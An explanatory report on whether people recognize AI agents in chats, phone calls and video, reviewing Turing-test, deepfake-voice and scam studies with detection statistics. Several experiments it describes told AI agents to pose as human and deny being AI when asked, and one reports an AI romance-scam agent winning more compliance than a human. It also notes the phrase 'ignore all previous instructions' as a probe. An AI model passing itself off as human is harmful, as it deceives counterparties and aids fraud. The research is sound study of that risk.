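# Do People Know When They Are Dealing With an AI Agent? Recognition, Disclosure Laws and Their Effects

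## What does it mean to know that the other side is an AI agent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal, such as a sale or a purchase, through several steps without a person approving each one. Businesses use AI agents to sell products, collect debts and interview job applicants, and consumers have begun to use them to shop and bargain. The person or firm an agent acts for is the principal, and the person, firm or program it deals with is the counterparty. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure by Design* that some of this business takes place by phone or messaging service, where people may still expect a human. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. Researchers and lawmakers therefore want to know whether counterparties can recognize an AI agent, what changes when someone tells them they are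 dealing with one, and what businesses should have to disclose.

Take an invented case. The owner of a bakery has a business loan that falls due in six weeks. The phone rings, and a friendly voice gives the name Dana, quotes the correct balance and offers a three-year renewal at 8.4%. The owner asks about early repayment, gets a clear answer and agrees to look at the papers by Friday. Whether the owner knew who or what was on the line breaks down into four separate matters:

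- Identity: whether Dana is a person or software. Telling the counterparty that it is dealing with an AI is identity disclosure. A business can make it at the start, before anyone asks (upfront disclosure), or only in answer to a question (disclosure on request).
- Principal: for whom Dana acts. The bank that holds the loan could place this call, and so could a broker who earns commission from several lenders.
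- Instructions: what the principal has told Dana to achieve. "Renew as many loans as possible" and "get the highest rate the customer will accept" could produce the same opening sentences. Telling the counterparty about such instructions is intent disclosure.
- Authority: whether Dana can bind the principal. The 8.4% may be an offer that the bank must honour once the owner accepts, or a figure that a loan officer can still change.

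The owner may learn any one of these without learning the rest. An owner who hears "this call uses an automated assistant" learns that the caller is automated, but nothing about the commission, the target rate or the agent's authority. Customers have long dealt with human salespeople who don't disclose their commissions and targets. AI agents add doubt about identity, and a mistake about identity can lead to other mistakes. A customer who thinks Dana is a human loan officer will probably assume that Dana has a loan officer's discretion, and perhaps some sympathy for the customer's business.

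Gausen and colleagues make a related distinction between identity and role. They class "Are you a human?" as a question about identity, which software can truthfully answer in only one way. "Are you a maths tutor?" is about a role, which software can fill. They also class "Are you a woman?" as a role question, because a system can adopt a persona. Under this scheme, the name Dana and a woman's voice are part of a role, so the bakery owner has heard no statement about identity, although many people would take the name as one.

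### What counts as an AI agent

A scripted bot could have made a similar call by following branches that someone wrote in advance, reading out the offer and sending the papers if the owner said "yes". An AI agent can handle a question that nobody foresaw, drop an argument that isn't working and call back the next day with different terms. An owner who thinks "that was a machine" is right in both cases, but only the agent can adapt its pitch to the listener.

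A loan officer who has a chatbot draft every email, then reads and sends each one, is a human counterparty, because a person still makes the decisions. Someone who recognizes the chatbot's style and concludes that no person is involved is mistaken. The boundary is blurred, though, because an officer who clicks "send" on two hundred drafts an hour approves them in name only.

When a fraudster speaks through a cloned voice, the sound is synthetic but a person runs the conversation, so the victim is wrong about which person is speaking. Gausen and colleagues list voice cloning for financial fraud among recent incidents. A fraudster could also hand the conversation to an AI agent with a cloned voice, and the victim would then be wrong about both identity and principal. Legal definitions, such as that of a "bot" in California, do not have to match any of these distinctions.

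### How common AI agents are

There seems to be no official count of AI agents in sales calls and customer service, though there is evidence that their use is growing. Gausen and colleagues write that people who call customer support may increasingly reach AI voices they cannot tell from human staff, and they point to products that make it easy to connect a voice model to a phone system.

Shopping has better numbers, though they measure different things. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that screens online orders for fraud, distinguishes three measures. AI-referred traffic is shoppers who click through from an AI assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. Agentic orders are those the agent itself placed, and they are the only one of the three in which the shop is dealing with an AI agent.

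Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites on Cyber Monday rose 91% in one year and 1,373% in two. Adobe measured this traffic by consumers clicking on a link, so the figures describe human shoppers referred by an AI service.

Purchases by agents were rare. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) put them below 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cited figures that the New York Times got from the payment processor Stripe. AI agents placed $20 million in orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. If total payments had stayed the same, agents would have accounted for one dollar in 2,000. Consumers' attitudes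 were consistent with this low use. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

The practice is also very new. Forter recorded 197 times as many agentic orders in Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season, probably in large part because there were so few in 2025. Meta introduced its shopping agent Muse only in September 2026, and by the last week of November it placed 53% of the agentic orders on Forter's network.

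Any such count leaves out agents that nobody recognized. In the week of November 23, 80% of the agentic orders that Forter identified went through the store's own pages, where the agent browses, fills in the forms and pays as a shopper would, up from 15% in early September. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agent Advantage* (October 2026) found that 90% of surveyed merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently follow an AI-driven visit through to a purchase. The real share of purchases made by agents is probably somewhat higher than the recorded share, but no one knows by how much.

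### Measuring recognition

Researchers who study recognition usually let people talk with a partner, or listen to one, and then ask whether it was a human or an AI. Two proportions describe the answers. The hit rate is the share of AI counterparties that people correctly call AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of human counterparties that people wrongly call AI. A high hit rate alone proves little, since a person who calls everybody AI has a hit rate of 100%. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

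d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula comes from a simple model in which every caller seems machine-like to some degree. Listeners' impressions form one bell curve for human callers and another for AI agents, and a listener answers "AI" when an impression passes their personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. A more suspicious listener has a lower threshold, which raises both hits and false alarms but does not change d′. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and people cannot tell AI agents from humans.

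Suppose a listener hears 100 calls from AI agents and 100 from loan officers, and answers "AI" for 70 of the agents' calls and 40 of the officers' calls. Then z(0.70) is 0.524, z(0.40) is −0.253, and d′, the difference between them, is about 0.78. That would be high compared with text chats, for which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a d′ of 0.117.

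Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is easier to understand, but it depends on how many of the callers are AI. The table compares that listener with two others, also invented, who cannot tell AI from humans.

| Listener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy if half the callers are AI | Accuracy if 5% of the callers are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2% | 2% | 0 | 50% | 93.2% |
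| Attentive | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 65% | 60.5% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 90% | 0 | 50% | 14% |

If only 50 of 1,000 callers are AI, the trusting listener is right 93% of the time, far more often than the attentive listener, who is the only one with any skill at telling the two apart. The attentive listener would judge 415 callers to be AI and be right about 35 of them, so more than nine in ten of the callers judged to be AI would be human. That share would be even higher where AI agents account for well under 1% of transactions, as in online shopping. An accuracy of 65% in a test with equal numbers of AI and human callers therefore does not predict accuracy on an ordinary day of phone calls, though d′ does not change with the mix of callers.

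### Truth-default theory and the detection of lies

Such tests are also artificial because somebody asks the question. Nobody asked the bakery owner to decide whether Dana was a machine. The communication researcher Timothy Levine has built a theory of deception around this difference. According to truth-default theory, described in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021), people take what others tell them at face value, without considering that it might be false, unless something triggers suspicion. Even a questionnaire with a scale for honesty can be a trigger. Levine considers the default sensible because most communication is honest, and in *When to believe lies* calls checking every incoming bit of information an unthinkable burden.

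The theory grew out of experiments on lie detection. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged the truthfulness of 4,435 others. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements from 16 strangers, most often on video with sound. The statements typically lasted under a minute, and the judges had no training or technical aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. The mean d′, a measure of how well judges distinguished lies from truths, was 0.24, where 0 is chance.

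Almost nine in ten of the groups in that analysis judged equal numbers of lies and truths, so the 54% has the same limitation as the 65% in the table. Bond and DePaulo also found that the groups that caught more lies believed fewer truths. They concluded that studies differed mostly in how suspicious the judges were and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. Levine's own experiments also found that suspicion makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognizing truths, and the two changes roughly cancel out. A general warning about AI agents may well have the same effect, leading people to recognize more agents but also to mistake more humans for agents, though evidence about lies cannot establish that.

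It is less certain how far truth-default theory applies to identity. Yan and colleagues extend it to suggest that people tacitly presume a fluent partner in an online conversation is human. Levine's nearest example comes from psychology laboratories, where research assistants often pose as fellow participants. Real participants almost never suspect them, and Levine puts accuracy at "near zero, not 54%". This estimate comes from a researcher's experience rather than a measured rate, and the assistants were humans in a false role. Still, it suggests that the hit rates from experiments, although some are low, overstate how well people recognize AI in daily life, because asking participants to choose between "human" and "AI" alerts them to the possibility. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) has since applied the theory directly to AI, focusing mainly on misinformation and fact-checking.

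Knowing that the other side is an AI agent is different from knowing whether what it says is true. If Dana gave the correct balance, rate and repayment terms and never claimed to be a person, the call contained no lie for the bakery owner to detect. The owner may still have believed that Dana was human, because a human name and an easy manner on the phone suggest a human to most people. An AI agent can also disclose itself in its first sentence and then misquote the early-repayment fee, and knowing that Dana is software would not help the owner notice the mistake.

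Detecting a lie and recognising software also require different checks. Levine argues that outside the laboratory people catch lies by comparing statements with facts, prior knowledge and the speaker's motives, and do much better that way than by watching behaviour. The owner can look up the bank's published rates or ring the branch. Those checks would show whether the offer was genuine, and perhaps for whom Dana was acting, but not whether Dana was software, since a person and a program can both quote a rate accurately. The popular image of a liar is not much use either. Bond and DePaulo describe a stereotype of someone anxious and conscience-stricken who fidgets and avoids eye contact, but the owner cannot look for fidgeting or eye contact in a synthetic voice on the telephone. The two tasks coincide only when the owner asks outright whether Dana is human and the software answers yes.

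## Can people recognize an AI agent in a written conversation?

When an AI agent is instructed to write like a person, most people who chat with it do little better than chance at telling whether it is human. The clearest evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, because they did not warn participants that AI might be present. They put 786 adults into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat about a shared task, such as ranking the items that survivors of a winter plane crash would need most. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents with names like Kevin and Stuart. The researchers told the agents to write short, casual messages with some spelling mistakes, and to deny being AI if asked. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted a message roughly half the time, which made its timing irregular.

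After the chat, participants labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure", which produced 1,572 judgments. They called 217 of the 685 AI teammates AI, a hit rate of 0.317. They also called 245 of the 887 human teammates AI, a false-alarm rate of 0.276. The resulting sensitivity (d′) was 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The interval includes zero, and even its upper end would be a very weak ability to tell AI from human teammates. About one answer in six was "not sure". Leaving those answers out raises the two rates to 0.38 and 0.33 but hardly changes the gap.

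Participants rated agents told to be supportive as much more supportive than agents told to disagree, so inattention doesn't explain the result. They also rated AI teammates as slightly less human than real people, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale. They noticed some difference, but not enough to label their teammates correctly.

### The cues people used and the cues that worked

Participants who suspected a teammate of being an AI tended to mention fast replies, repetition or a scripted manner. They were more likely to call a teammate human if it replied slowly and wrote in a chatty style. Yan and colleagues checked which features of the messages distinguished agents from people in groups of two humans and one agent. The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. They were also chattier than the humans, even though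 participants took chattiness as a sign of a person. Reply speed did not distinguish agents from people in these groups, and across the whole experiment slow replies were, if anything, a sign of an agent.

A statistical classifier that used these features identified the AI teammate in 95.3% of the mixed groups, compared with the third expected from guessing. It did just as well without any information about timing. The conversations contained plenty of evidence that participants failed to use. But the comparison is a little unfair to participants, because the researchers trained the classifier on labelled chats from the same experiment, where every agent followed one of two sets of instructions. The chatty style probably came from those instructions, and an agent with different instructions would show different signs of being an AI.

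Knowing more about AI did not seem to help. Among the 349 participants with AI literacy test scores, the correlation between that score and sensitivity was 0.075, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Age, education and personality made no clear difference either. However, each participant judged only two teammates, so the individual sensitivity scores are very noisy and a modest link could have gone undetected.

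### What a verdict of "AI" is worth

Suppose that 10% of a person's counterparties are AI agents, and that this person judges as well as the participants in that experiment. Out of 1,000 counterparties, 100 are AI, and the person calls 32 of them AI. The other 900 are human, and the person calls 248 of them AI. Only 32 of the 280 verdicts of "AI" are right:

P(AI | verdict "AI") = (0.10 × 0.317) / (0.10 × 0.317 + 0.90 × 0.276) ≈ 0.113

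A verdict of "AI" raises the probability that the counterparty is AI from 10% to only about 11%, and a verdict of "human" lowers it to only about 9.4%. Among 1,000 counterparties, someone who refused to deal with any that seemed artificial would turn away 248 people to avoid 32 AI agents, and would still deal with the other 68 agents.

A verdict of "AI" multiplies the odds that the counterparty is AI by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 1.15 here. If half of all counterparties were AI, the verdict would raise the probability from 50% to 53%. If only 10% were AI, a person would need a ratio above nine, such as a hit rate of 95% with a false-alarm rate of 10%, for their verdicts of "AI" to be right more often than wrong.

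### Turing tests

In a Turing test, the judge knows that a machine may be present and tries to find it. In the version Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions two hidden parties, one human and one machine, and decides which is the human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an early large-scale version in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a single partner. Players correctly identified whether their partner was a human or a bot in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot.

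Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used Turing's original arrangement. Judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then picked the one they thought was human. Some systems received the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received only the goal of passing as human and some background information. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that judges were trying.

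| AI system | Persona | Minutes | Share of games in which judges picked the AI as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 | 17% |

A share of 50% would mean that judges could not tell the difference. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored above 50%, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each party with their own idea of how people and machines write, and an AI system can fit their idea of a human writer more closely than a real person does. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. As in the group chats, neither knowledge of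 language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by the time of the 15-minute games. They also don't show whether a model needs a human to tell it how to seem human. In the UC San Diego news release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do it.

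*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, September 2026) tested whether Finnish judges could tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a human in Finnish. The researchers asked the model to write its own role instructions. They expected the judges to do well, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. However, 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability among the judges. The experiment also removed one possible clue by matching the length of the AI's answers to that of the human's.

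People can recognize AI text, and they do so more often when it is less well hidden, so much depends on how thoroughly the model is instructed to pass as human. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people into three-minute group chats with small, freely available models, and the people were right 72% of the time. The models' messages were more than three times as long as the humans', and the humans made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Even so, half of the participants that people named as human were AI. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed readers a real Reddit discussion beside one written by a model with no persona, and readers picked the real one 61% of the time. *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025) reports that people recognized AI chat partners fairly well. In one persuasion experiment,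 nearly everyone recognized an unlabeled chatbot.

### Questions that help and questions that mislead

Most judges in Turing tests talk as if they were getting to know a stranger. In the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about feelings, opinions, humor or experiences in 50%. Only 12% included tests of knowledge or reasoning. Judges were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, probably because models are trained on a great deal of text about both. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better at spotting AI whatever they typed.

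Judges most often cited language style as their reason, but they were more accurate when they looked at how a party handled questions or noticed that it did not know something. A gap in knowledge is now a fairly good sign of a human, because a model has to imitate such gaps.

Style especially misled Finnish judges. In 23 rounds of questions, they cited colloquial Finnish as proof that a person had written the answer. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. Judgments based on language produced about 20 more wrong answers than right ones in 58 rounds. Questions about the respondent's memories, tastes or routines worked somewhat better. So did attempts to exploit known weaknesses of language models, although the evidence for these was not quite statistically significant. Segersven and Henttonen note that language had been the most reliable clue in earlier imitation games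 between humans. The judges apparently relied on it for AI as well.

Practice might correct such rules. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students played a game in which they voted on which player was an AI. The odds of a correct vote rose by about 21% with each round, and were about 51% higher on the second day than on the first. The analysis covers only 215 votes, and the students may have learned the habits of one particular AI player. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, gave judges no feedback between rounds, so the judges had little chance to learn.

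Outside the laboratory, the more effective ways to detect an AI are socially awkward. A customer who types nonsense at a suspected bot will look foolish or rude if a person is on the other end. *RealityTest* (2026), a project of the AI Security Institute, asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say next in imagined conversations to find out whether they were talking to an AI. About 31% of the answers were direct questions, and 18% were personal ones, such as whether the other side was married. Only 3% were attempts to exploit a weakness of AI systems, and 37% contained no clear attempt to find out.

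### From games to transactions

An ordinary purchase is more like the group chats of Yan and colleagues than like a Turing test. The customer wants a refund or a price, talks to one counterparty with no known human to compare it with, and rarely tests whether it is human. But in a *RealityTest* survey of 503 people in Britain, 63% recalled having been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, and 90% of the experiences they described involved customer service. A typical service chat therefore falls between the two kinds of experiment, because the customer may be suspicious but is there for something else.

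It is hard to say how much suspicion alone improves recognition, because none of these experiments varied the warning while keeping the agents the same. Unsuspecting teammates did about as badly as suspicious judges did against well-disguised models, which suggests that the disguise matters more than the warning, at least in short text conversations.

Customers may recognize AI agents more or less often than participants did in the experiments. Many businesses have no reason to make a sales agent use slang or misspell words. An agent that writes polished paragraphs is closer to GPT-4.5 without a persona, which judges identified in 64% of games. But human service staff often write polished, scripted replies too, and such writing made people suspect human teammates in the group chats. One Reddit thread in the *RealityTest* collection is titled "Call center workers are tired of being mistaken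 for AI". Customers may therefore recognize more agents than the participants did but also mistake more humans for AI, which would leave sensitivity much the same. They may also be more attentive when money is involved, and Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether judges do better when more is at stake.

Among commercial settings, fraud is the closest match to the experiments, because a fraudster has a strong motive to disguise an agent. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance scams, in which criminals build trust over weeks of messages before asking for money. They had 22 people chat for a week with two partners and told them that both were human, although one was an AI agent. Participants trusted the agent more than the human operator, and 46% complied with the agent's request, compared with 18% for the human's. With so few participants,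 the gap is only about six people. Still, the result gives no reason to think that a longer conversation would expose the agent.

People may find it easier to recognize an AI agent when it imitates someone they know. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of them, using ten years of that author's messages. Friends and colleagues who had to pick the real author over the system did so in 13 of 20 rounds. That is more than half, but 20 rounds are too few to rule out guessing.

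### AI models as judges

Software can read the same conversations more accurately than people can. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games of Jones and Bergen and asked AI systems which of the two conversations was with a human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right 89% of the time. Two general-purpose language models came next, well ahead of the people who had held the conversations:

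| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The persona that misled people also misled the language models, probably because people and models both respond to a text's content and style. GPTZero relies on how predictable each word would be to a language model, and the persona hardly affected it. But its accuracy fell to 59% against ELIZA, which does not generate text the way a language model does. Both language models recognized ELIZA every time.

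Several features of the test make the AI judges look more capable than they are. The judges are newer than the models they had to recognize and may have seen those models' output in training. The human interrogators were also looking for an AI, so the transcripts contain probing questions that an ordinary sales chat would lack. Weaker models make poor judges, and the small ones in the study by Di Maio and colleagues were right only 47% of the time. So far, people still do better than AI judges on spoken dialogue, where *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 73% accuracy for people and 63% for the best AI judge.

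A customer or business also usually has only one conversation to assess, rather than a pair of which one is certainly human. On single conversations, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77%. If its error rate were the same for humans and AI, and 10% of counterparties were AI, about 28% of those it flagged as AI would be AI, compared with 11% for unaided people.

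## Can people recognize an AI agent on the phone or on video?

A voice or a face gives people more clues than text does, but how much these clues help varies widely between experiments. Listeners who heard a few seconds of a scam call could not tell synthetic voices from human ones, while those who heard up to a minute of recorded dialogue did much better. After a live video call, almost everyone said they had noticed the AI, but this is the weakest of the three results because the question was leading.

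### Short recorded clips

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans 16 openings of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. The callers claimed to represent a bank, a tax office, a lottery or a game show. Two men hired online recorded half of the clips, and two voices from the speech generator Play.ht read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners labeled each clip "AI", "human" or "uncertain".

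The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but they counted "uncertain" as a wrong answer, so 50% is the wrong benchmark. A listener who answered "uncertain" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would also average 37.5%. Sensitivity is more informative, and it was about zero. With so few listeners and only four voices, the result may depend heavily on those particular voices.

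Listeners took "um", pauses, stumbles, audible breathing, emotion and changes of pace as signs of a person, and they suspected voices that sounded smooth, crisp or monotone. But the researchers had written the same fillers and repetitions into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so these could not help listeners tell them apart. Some of the men read in a monotone, and listeners took them for machines. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Nearly half of the listeners were "very confident" about at least five clips. Listeners who had taken cybersecurity training got 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

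A much larger test found a moderate ability to recognize synthetic speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged single clips from real speakers and from 138 voice systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the synthetic clips and 64.1% of the real ones, for a d′ of about 0.92. They identified only 61.3% of the clips from commercial services, which a business would be likely to use, for a d′ of about 0.65. The game revealed the right answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, although part of that rise may be due to weaker players quitting sooner.

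In a 2021 version of the game, players identified 72.9% of the synthetic clips and 72.7% of the real ones. Müller and Choong conclude that people still hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as they did then but have grown suspicious of real speech. If players had only become readier to answer "fake", however, they would have caught about 80% of the synthetic clips in 2026. They caught a slightly smaller share than in 2021, and d′ fell from 1.21 to 0.92. The likely explanation is that the voices improved and people became more suspicious. Some of the change may also be due to the newer game's use of different recordings.

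People also find it hard to tell that a voice is a clone. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment with clones from a commercial service. Participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

### Recorded dialogues

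In *Human or Machine?*, 397 people listened to dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds and decided whether the second speaker was human or machine. To make the machine dialogues, volunteers talked in a recording studio with nine speech systems from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the prompts gave the system a human role, such as a mother hearing about a bad exam result, and told it not to mention its identity. The researchers discarded dialogues in which the system revealed itself.

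Listeners correctly identified 83.6% of the machine dialogues and 70.3% of the human ones, so d′ was about 1.51, far higher than in Yan and colleagues' text chats. Even so, if 10% of callers were AI, listeners this accurate would be right only about 24% of the time when they judged a caller to be AI.

To find out what gave the machines away, the researchers had annotators rate the dialogues on 18 features. The systems came close to humans in logic, pronunciation and memory of what the other speaker had said. Their delivery was much less human:

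- The rhythm was mechanically regular, and stress on important words was weak or misplaced.
- They rarely used fillers or hedges such as "probably", and their speech lacked breathing sounds.
- Their voices conveyed little emotion, even where the words did.
- They agreed, thanked and apologized too much, and their sentences sounded written.

The listeners in the scam-call study were partly right to treat fillers and breaths as signs of a human speaker. These speech systems, which had to compose their own replies, lacked both, but the cues no longer distinguished people from AI when the script included "um".

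In another part of the experiment, speech generators read out dialogues that the researchers had adapted from human conversations or had GPT-4o write in a conversational style. Listeners recognized only 63.8% of these, for a d′ of about 0.89, close to the figure for single clips in the online game. A synthetic voice thus seems harder to recognize when it reads human-sounding lines than when the system makes up its own replies. Listeners were not clearly more accurate with longer dialogues. Familiarity with AI helped, unlike in the text experiments. The most experienced listeners were right 78.8% of the time and the least experienced 64.2%.

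### Live video calls

Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, recorded 200 people in video calls with AI agents that had a moving face and a synthetic voice. The calls were supposed to last at least ten minutes. Each agent held a friendly chat, interviewed the participant for a teaching job, planned a party or told a story. The researchers instructed the agents to act human and never mention being AI. They did not tell participants in advance that they would meet an AI, only a "study representative".

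After the call, 80.5% of participants said they realized within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI agent. Another 13% said it took them 10 to 30 seconds, and only 1% said they never realized.

Participants were not warned that they might meet an AI, which makes the result more relevant to daily life, but the way the researchers questioned them largely cancels that advantage. They first told participants that they had been talking to an AI, and then asked how long it had taken them to realize this, "if at all". Someone who had felt vaguely uneasy could easily remember that feeling as recognition, and few people like to admit that a machine fooled them. The answers about timing are not very reliable either. One participant who chose "over 5 minutes" also wrote that the mouth and face had revealed the agent from the beginning.

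The experiment also had no human callers, so it has no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate d′. Some participants might have mistaken a person with a frozen picture and a slow connection for an AI. One participant made the opposite mistake. This person noticed glitches early in the call but thought they were a distraction, and did not recognize the agent.

Still, the participants described specific flaws, so many probably noticed something during the call. Five of the seven most common cues were visual: unnatural movement, odd facial expressions, an appearance that was too perfect, lips out of sync with the speech, and head bobbing. The other two were tone of voice and slow responses. A question before the debriefing, such as "Describe the person you spoke to", would have shown how many people had recognized the agent unprompted.

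### What a phone line removes

A phone call removes all visual cues, and a traditional line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. This narrow range makes the voice duller and hides some differences in audio quality, but it preserves the timing of speech and most of the rise and fall in pitch.

These remaining cues let listeners distinguish a human voice from a synthetic one fairly well when they hear both. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) simulated such a line and tested current voices from six companies. Listeners heard a customer speak, followed by two versions of the same reply, one from an actor and one from a voice system. They picked the system as sounding more like a real person in 19% of trials, so 81% of their choices were correct. For a choice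 between two voices, d′ is √2 × z(share of correct choices), or about 1.24 here.

A customer on the phone, however, has no human version to compare with. The actors also had an advantage, because they improvised their words in response to a customer, while the systems read those words from a transcript. The men in the scam-call study read from a script, which may be one reason listeners did much worse in that study. Call-centre staff who read from a script may be similarly hard to tell from AI.

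Among the synthetic voices Girard and colleagues compared, listeners found those that spoke faster and paused less between clauses more human. Software that detects AI on a phone line relies on nearly the opposite pattern. *FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026) found that synthetic speech has shorter gaps between words than human speech. Listeners who judge by fluency may therefore be mistaking a sign of synthetic speech for a sign of a human speaker.

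Sounding human also mattered less than one might expect. Other listeners, asked which agent they would rather talk to, chose the system over the actor in 36% of trials. They chose voices from the company Cartesia over the actors in 49%. Nobody told these listeners that any of the voices were synthetic, so their choices reflect how the voices sounded rather than attitudes to AI.

### Why the results differ

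The experiments differed in their tasks, the humans used for comparison and the AI systems. The d′ values in the second and third rows of the table come from the overall shares of correct answers.

| Study | What people judged | AI systems | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatti and colleagues | Scam-call clips of 10–15 seconds | Two Play.ht voices | About 0 |
| Müller and Choong | Single clips | 138 old and new voice systems | 0.92 |
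| *Human or Machine?* | Recorded dialogues of 20–60 seconds | Nine speech systems from 2024–25 | 1.51 |
| Girard and colleagues | Two versions of one reply, over a simulated phone line | Cartesia Sonic 3.6, Deepgram Aura-2, ElevenLabs v4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, gpt-4o-mini-tts, Rime Coda | 1.24 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Live video calls | Tavus faces with Llama-4 or GPT-4o; HeyGen faces with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini | Unknown |

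d′ was highest for dialogues in which the AI had to produce both the words and the voice, and lowest for clips in which people and machines read the same script. This fits the idea that people recognize an AI agent more by how it converses than by how its voice sounds. But the dialogues also used older systems than the phone-line test, and a newer system might be much harder to recognize. The video agents ran partly on small or old language models, and their faces probably become outdated just as quickly.

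### What a live call adds

On a live call, the listener can notice how quickly the other side answers, what happens when both speak at once, and how it handles an unexpected question. *Human or Machine?* left out most of these cues. The researchers evened out the pauses between speakers and removed many human dialogues with interruptions, because the speech systems could not yet imitate interruptions. People might have recognized the same systems more often in a live conversation.

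Delay was the most obvious difference in the video calls. English speakers usually leave about a quarter of a second between turns, while the agents took 3.79 seconds on average and once more than half a minute. Many voice agents use separate programs to turn speech into text, write a reply and read it out. Each handoff between them adds delay, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* explains. Yet slow responses made up only 6.6% of the cues that participants mentioned, perhaps because people are used to bad connections.

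Many systems interrupt because they treat a silence as the end of a turn. Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, replayed 300 moments from real conversations in which a speaker paused, the listener kept quiet and the speaker went on. GPT Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice started a reply at 98% or more of the pauses. GPT Realtime typically began about one second after the speaker stopped, Gemini after 2.7 seconds and Grok after 3.9. Since the typical pause lasted just under a second, most replies started after the speaker had resumed. When a turn had ended, Gemini and GPT Realtime typically talked for more than three times as long as the person had. No listeners judged these replies, so the study doesn't show that people use these possible cues to recognize an AI.

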